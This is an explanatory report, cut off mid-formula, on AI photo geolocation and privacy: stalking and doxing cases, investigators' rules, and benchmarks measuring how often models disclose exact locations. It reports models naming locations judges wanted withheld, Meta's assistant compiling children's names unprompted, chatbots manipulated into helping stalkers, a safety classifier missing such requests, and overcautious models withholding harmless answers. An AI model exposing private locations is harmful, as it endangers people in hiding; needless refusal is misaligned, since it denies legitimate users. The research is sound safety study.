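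He did this without AI and, as far as the reports show, without any special training. The main barrier was effort. Few people would think of examining a reflection in an eye, and fewer still would spend hours identifying it. A model in 2025 might have saved someone that determined some time, or it might have failed, since reflections were hard for the models too. The case is stronger evidence that one fan in many thousands would go to such lengths than that any fan would be able to. A model could change how many of the other fans try, particularly with photos that are easier to locate than Matsuoka's.

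### Known cases involving AI

So far the public warnings are based mainly on what the models can do. Shi and colleagues cite the stalking case with the reflected station, but it happened years before reasoning models existed. Privacy International describes no case in the summary of its February 2026 report. Neither source gives a confirmed example of someone using an AI model to locate a photo and then stalking or doxing the person who posted it.

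The closest thing to direct evidence is 404 Media's report that some members of the public asked GeoSpy's makers for help stalking specific women. Those men evidently thought location was what they lacked. Their requests show there was demand, but the report doesn't show that anyone found a woman this way.

It would be difficult to tell if a stalker had used AI to locate someone from a photo. Only 29% of victims in the 2019 survey reported the stalking to police. A woman who finds a man outside her new apartment usually can't tell whether he got the address by locating a photo, following her from work or hearing it from a cousin. The latest surveys also predate o3, since the Bureau of Justice Statistics finished collecting its data more than five years before the model came out and CDC finished about seven months before. If cases come to light, it will probably be because police looked through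 a suspect's chatbot history after arresting him for something else. The number of cases reported so far is therefore weak evidence of whether many or few have happened.

### What doxers start from

Doxers usually start with an online identity and work toward a name and an address, without needing to know where any photo was taken. For *Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame* (2017), Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues collected more than 1.7 million text files from Pastebin, 4chan and 8chan, where people often posted doxes, over about 13 weeks in 2016 and early 2017. They trained a program to recognize doxes, which made up about 0.3% of the files. Nearly a fifth of the doxes were duplicates or new versions of earlier ones.

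To check how well their software could extract details, Snyder and colleagues went through 125 doxes by hand:

| Detail | Share of doxes that included it |
|---|---|
| First name | 82% |
| Last name | 82% |
| Phone number | 66% |
| Skype account | 55% |
| Facebook account | 48% |
| Age | 45% |
| Twitter account | 34% |

Many of these 125 probably came from samples that dox-for-hire services had published as advertising, so they may be more thorough than the average dox. Still, their contents suggest that doxers work by linking accounts and records. Snyder and colleagues note that online tutorials explain how to find a person's name, address, phone number and criminal history, mostly from cheap sources. They also note that a hired doxer would compile a file for as little as $5.

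A doxer who already has the victim's name can probably buy the address at that price, so a model that can locate photos adds little for him. Buying the address is a harder baseline for the model to beat than using a search engine, and it was possible years before anyone could upload a picture to ChatGPT.

Snyder and colleagues also read 464 randomly chosen doxes. More of the victims were male than female. Many doxers explained why they chose their target, most often citing justice or revenge. One attached several paragraphs about his years of history with the victim and the wrongs he believed he had suffered. Such people pick a target because of a quarrel and then look for information, rather than going through strangers' photos to find someone to expose.

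Photos matter more when a doxer can't find someone by the usual means. An anonymous account may have no real name, reused username or phone number attached, but it may still have a picture of the view from a balcony. Photos may also help find a person who has moved and kept the new address out of public records, since a $5 file may list only the old one. With a photo of the target's street, the model could give the doxer a starting point that would be hard to buy, because purchased records contain only what someone has written down about the target.

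How precise a location a harasser needs depends on what he plans to do. Swatting, which often follows doxing, means making a false emergency call so that armed police go to someone's home. The caller can be on another continent, but he has to give the police an address. A guess that is off by half a kilometer is useless to him, although it would have been enough for the man who waited at Matsuoka's station.

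Doxing can harm people even if no one turns up in person. Snyder and colleagues followed the social media accounts listed in doxes and found that their owners were more likely than other users to close them. The effect shrank after social networks introduced new tools against abuse.

### From a place to a person

When a model locates a photo, it produces a point on a map, which still has to be connected to a person. Shi and colleagues tested photos assuming that the attacker has only one image, with no caption, name, posting history, date or rough location. Under those conditions, even a perfect answer would only identify a place where an unnamed person had been.

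This is often no obstacle for a stalker, because he already knows his target's name, or at least her face, and will recognize her when he sees her. Someone trying to unmask an anonymous account still has to work out which person at the location owns it, and there can be many candidates. In the earlier suburb example, a precise guess left an area of about 1,000 homes, or perhaps 2,500 residents at two or three per home.

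Other details can reduce that number quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the account's posts make it clear that its owner is a woman, that she is in her thirties, and that she works as a nurse. If half the residents are women, one in seven of those is in her thirties, and one in 50 of those is a nurse, the number of people who fit is

$$2{,}500 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{7} \times \tfrac{1}{50} \approx 3.6$$

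None of these facts would identify her on its own. By the same fractions, all three together would fit nearly half a million people in the United States if the location were unknown, so the location makes the other details dangerous. In practice, the harasser would also need a list of who lives in the area and what they do. Such a list may not exist or may be out of date, so the calculation gives the worst case for her.

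A set of photos helps in two ways. It gives more chances of a precise hit. If each photo has a probability $q$ of giving away its location to within a kilometer, and the photos are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ photos does so is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With $q$ at 10%, a single photo is fairly safe, but the probability that the model locates at least one photo is 65% for ten photos and 96% for 30. Real photos are not independent, because the model will tend to locate either most or few of the pictures taken on the same dull street, and a person looking at 30 guesses still has to work out which are right. Even so, a 10% success rate per photo is much less reassuring when someone can run the model on a whole feed.

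A series of photos can also distinguish where someone lives from where they have only visited. One picture outside a café shows that a person was there once, but if the same few streets appear behind them on weekday mornings all winter, they probably live or work nearby.

Putting all this together used to be slow, but AI assistants are increasingly able to do this kind of work. In September 2026 a mother in Utah posted a video of herself and one of her two young daughters singing in the car. She hadn't given the girl's name in the video or, she said, in any other post on the account. On Facebook, she saw Meta's built-in AI suggest that viewers ask, "Who's the child passenger?" She tapped the question, and the answer named both daughters, including the one who wasn't in the video (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*).

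The assistant then suggested asking how old the girls were. It worked out their ages from birthday posts and birth announcements, including a newborn's picture shared by the child's grandmother. Most of the information seems to have come from relatives' posts going back years.

The assistant did automatically what a doxer does by hand, combining scattered posts that were each harmless into a profile that nobody had agreed to publish. The user didn't even have to think of a question, so this took less skill than using a chatbot that waits for one. It was not photo geolocation, however. The assistant started from a named account rather than an anonymous picture, and it had a social network's worth of posts to draw on. Harrison Dupré doesn't report that it gave anyone's location, and it isn't clear how often it would do the same for other families.

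The incident suggests that being careful about what they post may not be enough to protect people who are hiding from someone. The mother had kept her daughters' names off her account, but the grandparents had not. Even if a woman who has moved away from a violent man stops sharing photos altogether, he may still be able to find her through a picture her sister took on a visit.

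## Legitimate uses and the rules investigators follow

People also locate photos to document war crimes, map flood damage and find abused children. Much of this work needs an exact location but not a private person's address, so a model that withheld only the locations of homes wouldn't affect it much. The exceptions include some of the most valuable uses, such as finding abused children, because the abuse often happens in homes and hotel rooms.

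Investigators have written rules about when to look for someone and what to do with the answer. These rules work mainly because other people see the work, but a person can ask a chatbot questions without anyone else seeing them. This lack of oversight probably matters less for stalkers, who never followed the rules, than for well-meaning but careless people.

### Who needs a location, and how exact

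The table gives rough judgments of what each kind of user needs, since nobody seems to have surveyed them.

| Use | How exact the answer must be | Is it a private place? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying war footage | The exact spot | Rarely, unless a witness filmed from home |
| Disaster mapping | A street or building | Sometimes, when a home is damaged |
| Finding missing people | Anything from a city to an address | Often |
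| Finding abused children | A country helps, but a rescue needs the building | Often |
| Accessibility | Usually a landmark or city | Rarely |
| Checking one's own photos | As exact as a stalker could get | Usually |

In August 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of killing 33 people or ordering their deaths. The evidence included videos of executions that had spread on social media. Such a video is much stronger evidence if investigators can show where and when it was filmed, and they often have to do this from another country. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, explains that international investigations often start long after the events and that governments may refuse access.

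Investigators are usually trying to locate a road, a field or a base. But if a witness films soldiers from a window of her home, anyone who works out the camera's position also learns where she lives.

Photo geolocation has a longer record of routine use in disaster mapping. PhotoMappers, a US volunteer project, has located photos of damage for emergency managers since 2017. Volunteers search social media and the news for photos and work out where each was taken, and an administrative team checks the locations before adding them to a map. The volunteers located 457 photos in three days during Hurricane Ian in 2022, and 677 during Hurricane Helene in 2024, when cloud made it hard to see the damage from the air.

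In *A Decade of PhotoMappers*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this work software could do. Their system compared each volunteer photo with street-level and satellite images of known places, one of which was the correct location. On 2,347 test photos, its first choice was correct 40.9% of the time, and its top ten included the correct location 69.5% of the time.

Both figures overstate how well the software would work for a volunteer, who starts without a list of candidates. The first figure was only 36.2% until Li and colleagues added a step that assumes each photo belongs to a different place. That assumption suited the test because they had removed near-duplicate locations from the archive, but in a real flood ten people may photograph the same bridge. They also treated the volunteers' answers as correct, so the test could not have shown the software to be more accurate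 than the volunteers.

They recommend that software offer several possible locations, with the evidence for each, and let a person choose, because a wrong location could send a rescue crew on a detour. That seems sensible for a volunteer, who can check ten places fairly quickly, but a stalker could also check them in an evening.

Missing-person searches come closer to what a stalker does, because they aim to find a particular individual. Trace Labs, a nonprofit, runs contests in which teams of up to four people collect public information about real cases for the police. Motherboard watched one contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, where the cases included a missing child and his mother, a woman in her forties from North Las Vegas, and a man who had vanished in Toronto. *OSINT Search Party CTF Contestant Guide* (Korn, Sell and colleagues, 2020) counts 30 contests and more than 250 cases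 since 2018. Photo geolocation is only part of the work. Police most often ask for information such as license plates, phone numbers and social media profiles under other names.

Governments run similar searches for children taken in war. Global Rights Compliance's *GRC participated in a coordinated effort led by Europol* (2026) describes how 40 investigators from 18 countries met in The Hague that April to trace 45 forcibly transferred Ukrainian children. The purpose of such a search is to find a private person's exact location.

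### A rooftop in Shenzhen

The best-documented legitimate use that requires finding a private location is Europol's Stop Child Abuse – Trace an Object campaign, which began in 2017. Europol, the EU's police agency, posts parts of abuse images with the people removed and asks the public where an object or view comes from.

INHOPE's *What is Trace an Object* reports that by November 2023 the public had sent almost 28,000 tips, investigators had identified a country 217 times, and police had removed 26 children from harm. The total had reached 31 victims by April 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol identifies 12 children amid over 300 exploitation datasets analysed* (2026). Europol's own specialist taskforces had helped identify 1,190 victims since 2014, so public tips account for a small part of the rescues. They still matter because Europol uses the campaign for images on which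 its other leads have run out.

Even identifying just the country can restart a stalled investigation, because police need to know which national force should take the case before anyone can look for the child.

In October 2018 Europol posted two heavily censored photos, with no visible writing, taken from a roof somewhere in Asia. People on Twitter suggested Malaysia, the Philippines, Indonesia and a former Soviet republic, though most thought southern China. One user pointed out that the architecture resembled Shenzhen's. Sixteen days after the post, a Finnish user named Olli Enne identified the building, having spent hours comparing hills, roads and roofs with satellite images.

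Bellingcat's *Europol's Asian City Child Abuse Photographs Geolocated* (2018) describes how the investigators, unable to confirm his answer from satellite images, turned to older street-level pictures on a Chinese mapping site. These showed the same red tiles and a pole on the same roof. The investigators estimated that Europol's photos were taken around 2008, based on which buildings had gone up or come down since. Their own search had stopped 1.2 km short of the right building.

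A current model might have shortened those sixteen days considerably. But a rule against locating private buildings would have blocked the search unless the model could verify that it was helping Europol.

### Blind users and people checking their own photos

Accessibility is a strong argument for models that describe pictures, but a weaker one for models that locate them. In 2023 Be My Eyes, an app for blind and low-vision people, tested GPT-4's descriptions, and OpenAI reported that 16,000 users were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day by September. A user who photographs a shop front to find out whether it is the pharmacy needs the model to read the sign, since her phone already has her location. She may also want to know where a friend took a vacation photo, which a sighted person might guess at a glance, but the name of the city or landmark is usually enough.

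People checking their own photos need the most exact answers. Willison gave o3 a picture taken near his home, and many people ran similar checks during the trend of April 2025. Someone who has moved to escape a former partner urgently needs to know whether the view from her kitchen window reveals her street. To find out, she would upload the same picture and ask the same question that her former partner would use to find her.

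If a woman asks a model to locate one of her own photos and it refuses, she learns nothing about how exposed she is. If it answers correctly, she can take the picture down. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the photo is safe, because a stalker might succeed with a different model, a second attempt or another of her photos.

### What the written rules require

No single code covers everyone who does this work. *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes* attributes this to the field's origins in intelligence, journalism, law and social science, whose ethical principles overlap but don't fully agree. OHCHR wrote its guidance mainly for people investigating war crimes and human rights violations. *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists (2026)* argues that this guidance reads like a law and is of little use to journalists, although it accepts that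 courts needed something like it.

Bellingcat's *Principles for Data Collection* (2020) sets out tests for using public material: whether it serves an investigation and the public interest, whom publication could harm, and how it might affect someone's private life. Trace Labs has contest rules and a *Code of Conduct*. Amateur photo-location forums, where people post a picture and ask strangers where it was taken, often run on Reddit. Those forums are subject to Reddit's site-wide rules and can add stricter ones.

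| Rules | Purpose | Proportionality | Publication | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHCHR | One the investigator can state and justify | Collect only what the purpose requires | Protect witnesses and victims, admit gaps, correct errors | Outside open-source investigation |
| Bellingcat | An investigation in the public interest | Weigh the benefit against harm and privacy | Private details only for public-interest reasons | No harassment, and openness about identity where possible |
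| Trace Labs | New leads for police on a missing person | Only information that could help the case | Findings go to police, with no case details in public | None with the person, family or friends |
| Reddit's site-wide rules | None required | No test | No private or confidential personal information | No harassment |

Reddit's rules restrict what people post, which leaves a gap for photo geolocation. Someone who posts a photo of an ordinary street and asks where it is has shared nothing personal, and neither has the stranger who names the street. A man could find his former wife's street this way without anyone visibly breaking a rule.

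OHCHR addresses that kind of danger more directly, telling investigators that public information can still raise privacy concerns. It warns of a "mosaic effect", in which facts that seem harmless on their own identify someone when combined. The earlier case of a nurse in her thirties on a known street is an example.

Trace Labs has the strictest rules on contact, counting even a like on a relative's post as harassment. Contestants may not try to log in to anyone's account or reset a password, partly because interference could spoil evidence in a criminal case. The founder says in *Letter to the Community from Robert Sell* that the scope had to be very narrow because the cases involve real people and police needed something valuable at low risk.

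The rule about who receives the findings may protect people even more. Andrin (2025) explains in *Search Party CTF 2025.11* that Trace Labs takes only cases in which the police have asked the public for help, explicitly or implicitly, and that volunteers summarize the results for the police force in charge. Some missing adults have good reason to hide, such as a woman whose violent husband has reported her missing. If contestants find her in another city, the police can check that she is safe and decide what to tell her husband, who could have learned where she was if her street had been posted on a forum.

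None of these rules bans disguise outright. Trace Labs encourages contestants to use alternate social media accounts for their own safety but forbids them to send friend requests. OHCHR also accepts anonymity for security but warns against misrepresentation, such as joining a closed group under false pretenses. Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices* (2020) tells researchers to be as clear as possible about who they are and what they want, but allows them to disguise their identity online when they have to. The current version also asks for care with the relatives of people in Bellingcat's stories.

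The rule on publication is the hardest of these to apply. In the Shenzhen case, Bellingcat published the exact building, although the photos were about ten years old and the residents in 2018 may have had no connection to the crime. A reader who tried to punish the offender could have confronted the wrong person. In an investigation of another Europol image, from Ukraine, Bellingcat gave the original source to Europol before publishing and left it out of the article to protect the victims. Giving the Shenzhen location privately to the police would also have served much of the purpose, but other investigators could not have checked the method.

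### How communities enforce the rules

Most enforcement happens before anyone publishes anything. Trace Labs expects contestants to read its guide and watch a briefing, and volunteer judges check each submission as it arrives. Breaking the rules can get a team disqualified and its members banned. In *TraceLabs Flag Categories Guide*, an experienced contestant recalls that his team lost its place in one of his five contests because a newcomer unwittingly broke the rules by using a forbidden technique, even though it wouldn't have alerted the missing person.

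Bellingcat relies on editors and its community. Its staff held back the Shenzhen answer until they had matched it to independent pictures. Bellingcat asks people who join its volunteer community to already have some grounding in open-source research, and directs beginners to training and its public Discord server (a group chat). A staff member told Nieman Lab that ordinary members of the server usually correct someone who breaks the rules before moderators have to.

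Investigators have their reputations to protect, so they have a reason to follow the rules even when no moderator is around. An organization that publishes a wrong location under its own name is less likely to be believed next time. Police would presumably stop taking reports from Trace Labs if its contestants started phoning relatives. Human rights investigators also risk having a court exclude evidence obtained by violating a person's privacy, and OHCHR reminds them that they may have to defend their methods at trial.

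All of this requires someone to see the work. Newcomers also need time to absorb the norms. They used to have it, because learning to locate photos took months or years and they mostly learned from people who already followed the rules.

### Locating photos without joining a community

A chatbot lets someone skip all of that, so the norms could lapse just as the skill becomes common. Nobody seems to have tested this, for instance by comparing what people do with locations from a model and from a forum, but the worry is reasonable. The Trace Labs newcomer learned of his mistake because organizers were checking the team's work. The men who wanted help stalking specific women met resistance from GeoSpy's makers because they had to ask a person. If someone sends the same photo to a chatbot, no one checks his work, and perhaps no one will ever ask why he wants the location.

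But these norms never bound the most dangerous people. As far as the reports show, the man who attacked Ena Matsuoka neither learned from an investigators' community nor asked one for help. Human helpers don't always refuse, and a few of the stalkers at the Australian clinic got help from detectives or acquaintances. A forum is also easy to fool, because a man can say that a picture of his former wife's street shows his grandmother's old neighborhood.

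So the norms made it more awkward for stalkers to get help from people with this skill, but didn't prevent it. A man who couldn't locate a photo himself had to lie to people who could, wait for their answer, and leave a request that others might remember. With a chatbot he doesn't have to lie, and the only record may be a chat log that nobody else reads.

The norms probably did more to restrain people who meant no harm. Suppose a woman sees a video of a man kicking a dog and wants his address so she can tell his neighbors. In a well-run group, someone would probably tell her to go to the police and not to post the address. If she asks a chatbot instead and it answers, she gets a street name without that advice. People like her probably far outnumber stalkers, and they are the ones whom rules about purpose and publication could influence.

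This assumes a well-run group. Some groups make people like her more reckless.

### The Boston Marathon misidentification

On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured hundreds. Reddit users set up a forum called r/findbostonbombers and searched spectators' photos for suspicious people with bags. They picked out several innocent men.

On 18 April the FBI released pictures of two suspects. Some users thought one of them looked like Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University who had been missing for a month. Overnight, people on Twitter spread a false report that the Boston police had named him over their radio, and some journalists repeated it. Strangers bombarded his family with accusations and abuse, and the family took down the Facebook page they were using to look for him. By morning the authorities had identified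 the bombers as the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. On 23 April people from Brown's rowing team found Tripathi's body in a river in Providence, Rhode Island. He had apparently died before the bombing.

Reddit already had a rule against posting personal information. Its general manager, Erik Martin, said in a public apology that the company had introduced the rule because earlier hunts of this kind had often identified the wrong person. The forum's rules also rejected vigilante justice. But the moderators were volunteers trying to control a fast-growing crowd, and they couldn't delete names that had spread to Twitter.

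Members also had little training. Most were new, used pseudonyms, and risked little by being wrong, but they could gain a lot of attention by being first. The Shenzhen search also drew strangers on social media. Most of their early suggestions were vague or wrong, but they were guessing countries and cities rather than accusing anyone. When one of them named a building, Bellingcat checked it against pictures he had not used.

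The users' basic error was to treat a resemblance as an identification. If a search covers $N$ people or places, and a fraction $f$ of them look as much like the picture as the chosen one does, the number of equally good matches is about

$$N \times f$$

Suppose a model picks a house as the one in a photo, and one house in 5,000 would match the photo equally well (the figures are invented). A metropolitan area with 500,000 houses would contain about 100 such houses, so the resemblance alone gives the model's choice about a 1% chance of being right. Searching a wider area makes a close match easier to find but weaker as evidence. Telling the right house from the other 99 requires independent evidence, such as the shape of a hill behind it.

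### Confident wrong locations

The accusation against Tripathi seemed stronger as more people repeated it, because each of them looked like another source. Someone who gives a photo to several AI models may likewise take their agreement as confirmation, but the models may have made the same mistake for the same reason, as many older models did with the Ferris wheel at Noordwijk. Getting the same answer from one model three times is even weaker evidence.

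A small error can be more dangerous than a large one. If a model places a woman in the wrong country, a former partner who knows roughly where she lives will ignore the answer. He is more likely to believe an answer that gives the wrong street in the right suburb, because it fits what he already knows. Bellingcat saw a harmless example in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot was told that a photo came from Ottawa and placed it at a hotel entrance a few hundred meters from the correct intersection. Today's models are far more accurate, so more of their mistakes will be near misses like this.

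The harm then falls on someone who never appeared in the photo. A family could receive threats meant for a stranger, or a swatting call could send armed police to their home. They may have posted nothing online, so being careful with their pictures wouldn't have protected them, and they might never learn why it happened.

A wrong answer in a private chat reaches one person, while the accusation against Tripathi in the Boston case reached millions, so most such mistakes should do much less damage. But public mistakes are easier to correct. Journalists and police could contradict the story about Tripathi within hours, and Reddit could apologize. OHCHR recommends that investigators correct their own errors and give people a way to report them. A man acting alone on a chatbot's answer has no such process, and he may not learn that the answer is wrong until someone at the address tells him.

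## Whether models can refuse the right requests

A forum member can ask a stranger why he wants to know where a photo was taken, and decline to help if the reason sounds wrong. A chatbot could provide some of the same protection by refusing or by naming only the city, but so far chatbots do this badly. In the most direct test, most models gave away locations that people thought they should withhold, and the most cautious model also withheld many that people were happy for it to share. Training could reduce both kinds of mistake, but it can't teach a model to tell from a photo alone whether the person asking took it or is trying to find the person who did.

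### What the companies' rules cover

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version instructed models not to respond to requests for "private or sensitive information about people", even when the information was available online (OpenAI, 2025). What counts as private depends partly on context. A model could give out a mayor's office number but not her personal one. If someone asked for the home addresses of a company's staff, the model was supposed to decline and suggest another way to reach them. Neither users nor developers building on OpenAI's models could switch this rule off.

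The rule's examples all involve contact details or personal records, and none involves a photo. To apply the rule to a photo, a model has to recognize that the location would be private information about someone. This is easy if the user asks where the woman in the picture lives, but harder if the user uploads a photo of a house with no people in it and asks "Where is this?", because the question seems to be about a building.

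Rules about identifying people are separate from rules about locating them. The safeguards that OpenAI announced in 2025 should stop a model from identifying a stranger by their face. They don't protect a woman whose former husband is looking for her, since he already knows her name. They also don't apply to a photo of an empty street.

Under the 2025 Spec, a model should also refuse when the user indicates that he wants to do something illicit, even if it would have given the same information in another conversation. If his intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should assume the best and help, and it should never ask about his purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. Under these rules, the model should refuse a man who says he is going to surprise the girlfriend who blocked him, but a man who uploads the same picture without comment may get an address. The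 rule should still stop some people, since the men who wanted GeoSpy's makers to help them stalk specific women said so openly.

The 2025 Spec also let models reorganize or translate private material that a user supplied, such as an alumni directory, because the user already had it. But it did not let them infer missing parts. A photo's location is a missing part, so the exception presumably doesn't cover photo geolocation. The Spec also made no "good cause" exception for sensitive personal data, so if a location counts as private, even a reporter with an excellent reason for wanting it would not qualify for one.

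OpenAI has since reorganized the Spec, publishing the new version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says this version groups its guidance under five values, including care and minimizing harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. A new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what a user intends. Both changes could help someone in hiding, because care includes considering her circumstances as a person affected by the answer, and because earlier messages might reveal why a user wants to find her.

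The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and thought them similar in practice. But the explanation of the rules nobody can override now puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information, a change he dislikes. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026), so the document describes what OpenAI wants, not necessarily what ChatGPT will do with a given photo.

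Anthropic relies less on rules of this kind. Its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the model should act and why, emphasizes character and virtue, as Mowshowitz points out. A model trained that way has to infer that the view from a bedroom window calls for care. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more careful about locations than OpenAI's or Google's models. But Anthropic released it in May 2025, eight months before publishing the current constitution, so that document can't explain the model's caution.

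### Twelve hundred photos

Yang and colleagues built VLM-GeoPrivacy to test whether models disclose as much as people think they should. They started with more than 100,000 images from older geolocation collections. An AI model picked out those that showed people, sensitive events, personal details or private spaces, and the researchers reviewed its choices by hand. They favored difficult cases, such as photos with a small street sign or a license plate in the background.

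For each of the 1,200 photos Yang and colleagues kept, human judges chose one of the three levels described earlier: (1) a refusal or anything vaguer than the country, (2) the country or city, or (3) the exact place. Agreement between the judges was high, at 0.83. The researchers then asked each model where the photo was taken and compared the exactness of its reply with the judges' choice. Another AI model sorted the replies into the three levels, and people who checked 640 of the replies agreed with its sorting 96% of the time.

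| Model | Too exact | Too vague | Matched the judges | Said too much when it should have withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 45.3% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% | 47.5% | 86.0% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.0% | 22.8% | 43.2% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.5% | 22.0% | 48.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 49.3% | 20.4% |

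The last column covers only photos for which the judges wanted a refusal or an answer vaguer than the country. GPT-5 named at least the country for five out of six of these photos.

o3 had the best match with the judges, at 49.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 was almost level with it despite making mostly the opposite mistake. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to which model a person in hiding should hope her stalker uses.

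Although o3 reasoned about each picture, its 49.7% agreement with the judges was only about nine percentage points better than refusing every request. Chen and colleagues counted the judges' choices for the 1,198 photos still available: 485 to withhold the location, 240 to give the country or city, and 473 to give the exact place. Refusing every request would therefore match the judges on 40.5% of the photos, and always giving an exact location would match them on 39.5%.

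The scoring is based on how specific a reply is, even if the location is wrong. GPT-5 came within 1 km on only 28.7% of the photos, so some of the addresses it should have withheld were probably somebody else's. Those replies wouldn't help a stalker find the target, but they could endanger whoever lives at the address.

The test also includes very few photos of homes. Yang and colleagues had a model sort the photos by what made them sensitive. It put 61% under people who happened to be in the foreground or background, 15% under portraits, about 11% under sensitive events such as protests, and 2.5%, or about 30 photos, under private spaces, indoors and out. Each photo went into one category, so some of the portraits may show homes too. Still, the headline rates mostly describe how models handle photos of strangers in public places, so they are weak evidence of how models handle photos of homes.

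### Why the models get the level wrong

Some models are better at identifying the right response than at giving it. Yang and colleagues gave the models a summary of the judges' guidelines and asked them to pick a level from a list. GPT-5 chose correctly for 64.7% of the photos and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 66.6%, each about 19 points higher than when it just answered the question. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly for 47.8%, slightly worse than when it just answered.

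It also helped to show GPT-5 three photos similar to the new one, each marked with the right level of disclosure, which reduced its over-disclosure by 24.9%. To do this for every picture a user uploads, a company would need a large stock of judged photos and a reliable way to find similar ones.

The models reacted too weakly to the things that worried the judges. They withheld the location somewhat more often when a face was visible, but all five models in that comparison still withheld it less often than the judges wanted.

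In some cases, smaller models gave overly exact locations less often than larger ones. GPT-4.1-mini did so for 29.5% of the photos, compared with 44.0% for the full GPT-4.1. Yang and colleagues think this is probably because small models have lower confidence in where a photo was taken and so decline more often. If so, the difference comes from small models' weaker geography, and it will disappear as they improve.

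All these figures come from asking a single plain question. Persistent or adversarial questioning made most of the models disclose more, and a study reported in October 2026 found that people could manipulate chatbots into helping stalkers. The rates in the table are therefore closer to what a casual user would get than to what a determined one could.

### Photos of homes

DoxBench, a set of 500 photos that Luo and colleagues took in California, includes far more homes. They asked the models for an address in a fixed format and counted any other reply as no answer, which pushed the models toward exact answers.

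| Model | Photos answered |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% |
| o3 | 80.8% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% |
| QvQ-Max | 66.7% |
| o4-mini | 53.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.0% (15.6% with extended reasoning) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.4% (9.5% with extended reasoning) |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% |

The missing answers can't be assumed to be refusals. A reply of "somewhere in Irvine" would have been helpful and fairly discreet, but it would count here as no answer. Llama 4 Scout answered for about a third of the photos and the larger Llama 4 Maverick for nearly nine in ten, and it seems unlikely that Meta trained one to be so much more protective than the other. Scout may just have had lower confidence in its guesses or been worse at following the format.

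GPT-4o answered only 13.0% of the photos in DoxBench, but in VLM-GeoPrivacy it gave too exact a location 44.2% of the time, nearly as often as GPT-5. It may refuse to locate homes more often than public places, which would be sensible. Or a demand for a street address may trigger its privacy training when a casual question does not, which would be much less useful. The two tests differ in both photos and wording, so they can't show which explanation is right. Wording clearly affects some models. Changing the form of the request raised one Claude model's answer rate by 25 percentage points.

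Both Claude models answered less often with extended reasoning, but o3, a reasoning model, gave answers for six times as many photos as GPT-4o. Whether a model answers seems to depend less on how much it reasons than on what its developer trained it to do with its conclusions.

Skipping a photo protects someone only if the model could have helped locate it. When Luo and colleagues got GPT-4o to answer photos it had skipped, it placed 11.6% of them within 564 m, about twice the non-experts' rate on the full set. The figure for Claude Opus 4 was only 3.9%. By skipping photos, GPT-4o had therefore withheld some information a stalker could have used, while Opus 4 could have revealed little about most of the photos it skipped.

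Luo and colleagues also tested an external safeguard, Llama Guard 4, a separate model from Meta that screens what goes into and comes out of a chatbot. It consistently labeled the photos and questions safe, probably because it screens for content such as violence, nudity or threats, which an ordinary picture of a street doesn't contain. The harm lies in the chatbot's answer, which doesn't exist yet when the photo and question are screened.

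As noted earlier, fixed written instructions blocked harmless questions and let risky ones through. Chen and colleagues later measured the same problem by adding a privacy policy to the instructions of four small models. With Llama 3.2, the share of replies that were too exact fell from 40.7% to 23.9%, but the share that were too vague rose from 20.6% to 40.7%, and agreement with the judges fell slightly. The policy made the model vaguer in general but no better at telling a landmark from a home. It had little effect on Qwen3.5.

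### Limits that an administrator sets

One option is to take the judgment away from the model. In the 2024 system from the GPTGeoChat project, described earlier, an administrator sets how precise a location the model may give, and a moderating layer withholds anything more exact. The limit applies to the whole conversation, so a user shouldn't be able to get from the city to the street by asking a series of smaller questions.

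Limiting how precisely a model can locate a photo, according to who is using it, suits an organization that knows its users and has a clear policy. A newspaper could let its verification desk have exact locations, and a school could limit its pupils to the country. Yang and colleagues accept that this may work well in such places, but a public chatbot has no administrator who knows why a stranger is asking. If its maker sets the limit at the city, the chatbot will decline even harmless requests, such as naming the casino that has the replica Eiffel Tower. Chen and colleagues also point out that supporting several policies can mean training a separate model for each.

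### Steering the model from inside

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a method that tries to make the model choose the level itself. It builds on their finding that a model's internal state indicates the right level more accurately than its answer does.

A model represents the picture and the question as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Chen and colleagues averaged the hidden states for photos at each of the three levels and found that the averages lay roughly in order along one direction, from exact to withheld. They could then score any new photo by how far along that direction it falls:

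$$u = (\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}) \cdot \mathbf{a}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's hidden state just before it answers, $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is its average over the example photos, and $\mathbf{a}$ is the direction. A high score means the model should say less. Two cut-offs divide the scores into the three levels.

While the model writes its answer, the method nudges the hidden state toward the chosen level:

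$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

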